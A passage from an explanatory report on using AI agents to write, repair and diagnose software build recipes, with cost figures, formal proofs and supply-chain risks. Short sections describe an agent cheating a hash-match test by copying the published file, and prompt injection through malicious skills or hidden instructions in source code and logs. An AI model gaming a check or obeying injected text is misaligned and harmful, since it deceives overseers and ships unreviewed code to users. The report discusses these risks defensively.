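| Engineers writing or fixing recipes | $28,400 | $120,000 |
| Review | $22,500 | $22,500 |
| Total | About $51,000 | $142,500 |

The agent reduces the cost by about 64 per cent, and model fees make up only 0.2 per cent of what remains, so there is little sense in economising on the model. Skipping refinement would save the company $57 in model fees but leave it with 166 packages to fix instead of 71, which would cost another $38,000. A model ten times as expensive would pay for itself if it got three more packages right.

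Skipping review would seem to save $22,500, but review is how the company finds the 50 packages that build and don't work.

If every package needs one substantial update a year, maintenance adds about $37,000 a year. The model costs $75 of that, review again costs $22,500, and fixing the 37 failed updates costs $14,800. The wages and hours are assumptions, but the model's share would stay tiny for any realistic values.

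### Other build systems and harder repairs

*LLMs as Packagers of HPC Software* (Melone, Nichols and colleagues, 2025) describes SpackIt, an agent that writes recipes for Spack, a package manager for supercomputers, and repairs them after failed builds. GPT-5's recipes installed 19.7 per cent of the time when it had one attempt and no example recipes, and 82.9 per cent of the time when it had two recipes for similar software and up to five attempts.

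Human-written recipes installed only about 76 per cent of the time on the same system, but the comparison favours the AI. SpackIt could keep trying until a recipe worked on that system, while some of the human-written recipes pointed to software that no longer builds anywhere. GPT-5's recipes also included, on average, fewer than half of the build options in the human-written ones. The models may have seen some of the human-written recipes during training, and SpackIt's success rate was about 13 per cent lower on software that Spack didn't already include.

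Repairing software for a different type of processor is harder. *Can Language Models Go Beyond Coding?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 268 packages that built on x86-64 processors, the usual kind in PCs, but not on ARM, or the reverse. Each model had up to three rounds of repair. GPT-5 did best, but took about half an hour per package in the easier direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired fewer than 10 per cent in either direction. Models misread long error logs, and sometimes edited the source correctly but did not repackage it before uploading it.

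Some of this work doesn't need a language model. Hassanshahi, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reproducibility*, extended Oracle's tool Macaron to read a Java project's release instructions on GitHub and work out the build command and Java version. They tried it on 200 popular packages from Maven Central. It wrote build instructions for 134, and 40 of those built at first. They then moved the failed builds to another machine and used the error logs to correct wrong Java versions, after which 58 more built. An AI agent could probably have made many of the same corrections, but it could not have helped with the 12 packages whose source repositories were private or missing.

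| Study | Task | Best success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monis and colleagues | Write a Nix recipe | 95.3% |
| Monis and colleagues | Update a Nix recipe | 87.6% |
| Melone and colleagues | Write a Spack recipe | 82.9% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Repair an x86-64 package for ARM | 63.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Repair an ARM package for x86-64 | 29.5% |
| Hassanshahi and colleagues | Recover build instructions for a Java package, without a language model | 49%, after corrections by people |

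These rates measure how many packages built or installed, not how many were reproducible, so a company would still have to build each package twice and compare the results.

### Diagnosing mismatches

AI may also help diagnose the thousands of harmless mismatches that make rebuilding laborious. After two people had diagnosed 48 mismatched packages by hand, Solarin and colleagues gave 134 more to a coding agent. The agent had to test every explanation. If it suspected that a different version of a build tool had caused the mismatch, for example, it installed that version, rebuilt the package and checked whether the result was closer to the published file. A second agent reviewed each diagnosis.

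At the human rate, those 134 packages would have taken between 67 and 134 hours. Solarin and colleagues don't report how long the agent took or how often people agreed with it, and they warn that a change that helps may address only one of several causes. However, if the corrected rebuild matches the published file exactly, a defender doesn't have to trust the agent's reasoning, because the match is good evidence that the earlier mismatch was harmless. If the rebuild only comes closer, the remaining difference could still hide an intruder's change.

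Packaging suits language models, which make many mistakes but can easily try again. Nix or Spack tests each recipe within minutes, and the model can use the error log to improve the next one. Clearer error messages help more. When Melone and colleagues added a tool that checks recipes for common faults, the success rate of GPT-4.1, an older model, rose from 38.9 to 60 per cent.

An exact hash match is an even stricter test, but an agent whose only goal is to match the published file could cheat by writing a recipe that downloads and copies it. The rebuilder should therefore use a hermetic build, with only source code and approved tools as inputs.

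### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Formal verification is another labour-intensive way to gain confidence in software. An expert writes a mathematical proof that a program has a certain property, and software called a proof checker confirms each step. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the length of the proofs. That is too much for anyone to read, but a proof checker verifies the proofs, so people need to read only the statement of what Claude proved and the assumptions behind it.

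The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every input. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that 239 of the project's test programs would finish normally on any input under 64 megabytes, with no crash, memory error or failed internal check. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years, and had to repair some libraries before it could prove anything about them.

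Proofs like these could prevent some of the unpatched flaws that rebuilding and attestation don't fix. But they apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, while most servers use x86-64 or ARM. They also don't cover parts of a library that the test programs never reach, or show that the library gives the right answers. A malicious line that sends passwords to an outside address could finish normally and satisfy the proof.

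A proof's guarantee also depends on the software that the program runs on. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) tested a version of the compression library zlib that had been verified in Lean. The test revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime, which the verified program needs to run.

### Correct builds of harmful packages

An agent will package malicious source code as competently as any other, and rebuilding the package from its recipe will not reveal the problem.

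The recipe can also record the wrong hash from the start. Nix requires a hash for everything a build downloads. When Vibenix doesn't have one, it enters a dummy value, lets the build fail and copies the downloaded file's hash from the error message. Human packagers do the same. Like a lockfile, the recorded hash protects only against later changes to that file.

People might catch such problems by reading the recipes, but an agent can write recipes faster than anyone can read them. At about 40 lines each, 300 recipes come to 12,000 lines, nearly all of them routine, and a reviewer's attention will drift. An ordinary program could sort the recipes before review. A recipe that takes every dependency from Nixpkgs needs only a quick look, while one that downloads files from elsewhere or turns off a test should get the full 45 minutes.

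### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone registers one of these invented names and publishes malware under it. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave almost 40,000 programming tasks to each of five recent models. Between 3.6 and 5.0 per cent of the packages they mentioned didn't exist, about the same rate as commercial models in 2024. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several models. Churilov estimates that finding the names would cost an attacker about $1,160, and registering them is free.

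Few attackers seem to have exploited invented package names so far. People registered about 1 per cent of the names within six months, and many of those packages may be innocent. But at least 23 of the names the models suggested had belonged to malware that the registries removed, and someone uploaded malware under another after the experiment.

An agent that tests its work will notice most invented names, because the download fails. It won't notice a name that an attacker has registered, because that download succeeds. Testing therefore removes the harmless mistakes and leaves the dangerous ones. Suppose an agent chooses eight dependencies for each of 300 packages and invents 4 per cent of the names. At Churilov's rate of registration, the number of invented names that lead to a real package is

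300 × 8 × 0.04 × 0.01 ≈ 1

Churilov's results are only a rough guide, because the models answered programming questions and didn't write build recipes. The risk is lower with Nix if the agent takes dependencies only from Nixpkgs, where a stranger can't simply register a package name.

*Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes how attackers can also steer a coding agent towards a package of their choice through malicious "skills", which are files of instructions that users add to the agent. Blocking invented package names would not prevent this, because the attacker can publish the package first.

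### Agents that can publish packages

An AI agent with permission to publish packages comes close to being a fifth place of entry, although the field reports gave little reason to add one to the original four. A packaging agent reads introductions, source code and error logs, all of which strangers can write. A hidden instruction in any of them might lead the agent to add a dependency or release a version that nobody has reviewed. The agent would use its own permissions, so the intruder would not have to steal a password, and the release could carry valid provenance. None of these packaging studies tested an agent on a project designed to deceive it.

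As in the TanStack attack, a stranger's input would reach a process with publishing rights, and the same precautions should help. The agent can work on a machine that holds no credentials and propose changes for a person to approve. Projects can also turn on npm's staged publishing and require a second review of the agent's changes, even though SLSA allows an exemption for automated tools.

### Costs that nobody has tested

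AI has made only some of the work cheaper.

| Cost | Evidence that AI reduces it |
|---|---|
| Writing recipes for open-source packages | Strong for Nix and Spack |
| Updating and repairing recipes | Good for Nix, mixed when the processor changes |
| Diagnosing mismatches | Promising, but nobody has measured the saving |
| Persuading teams to change their build pipelines | None |
| Converting old or closed software | None |
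| Running independent rebuilders | None |
| Making attestation hardware trustworthy | None |

An agent might well help a company convert its private programs, but a build pipeline that engineers have customised for 30 years is very different from a small Python library. A model can write a rebuilder's instructions, but the rebuilder also needs computers, storage and an operator whom the other rebuilders don't control. If every rebuilder uses the same AI-written instructions, they will all repeat the same mistakes, much as they would with a shared compiler. AI-written code also won't repair the memory encryption in processors that companies already own.

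### Whether attackers gain as much

Attackers can use the same method of trying, reading the error and trying again, because an exploit either works or fails. Shehada and Qian's agents used public fixes to attack Android phones in this way. Attackers also have less to check, because they may need only one of many attempts to work. The company needs nearly all of its 300 packages to work and has to pay people to check them.

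Defenders have the advantage of being able to write build recipes months before anyone finds a flaw. Everyone who uses a package can also share its recipe or proof, whereas an exploit stops working on each machine that receives the patch.

How much faster repairs help depends on what else slows the company down. Suppose that, in the exposure-time example, an agent and a reviewer cut the time to build the fix from six hours to one, while searching and deployment take as long as before. Against an exploit that takes ten hours, the exposure becomes

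72 + 1 + 48 − 10 = 111 hours

instead of 116. Attackers gained far more when the time to write an exploit fell from ten days to ten hours, because that took the company's exposure from zero to 116 hours.

The same agent is much more useful to a company that already has declared configurations and needs only one hour to search and two to deploy. Its response time falls from nine hours to four, and its exposure to an exploit that takes 30 minutes falls from 8.5 hours to 3.5. This assumes that most of the other six hours went into repairing the recipe. If the flaw is in a core library and thousands of packages need rebuilding, the builds will take as long as before.
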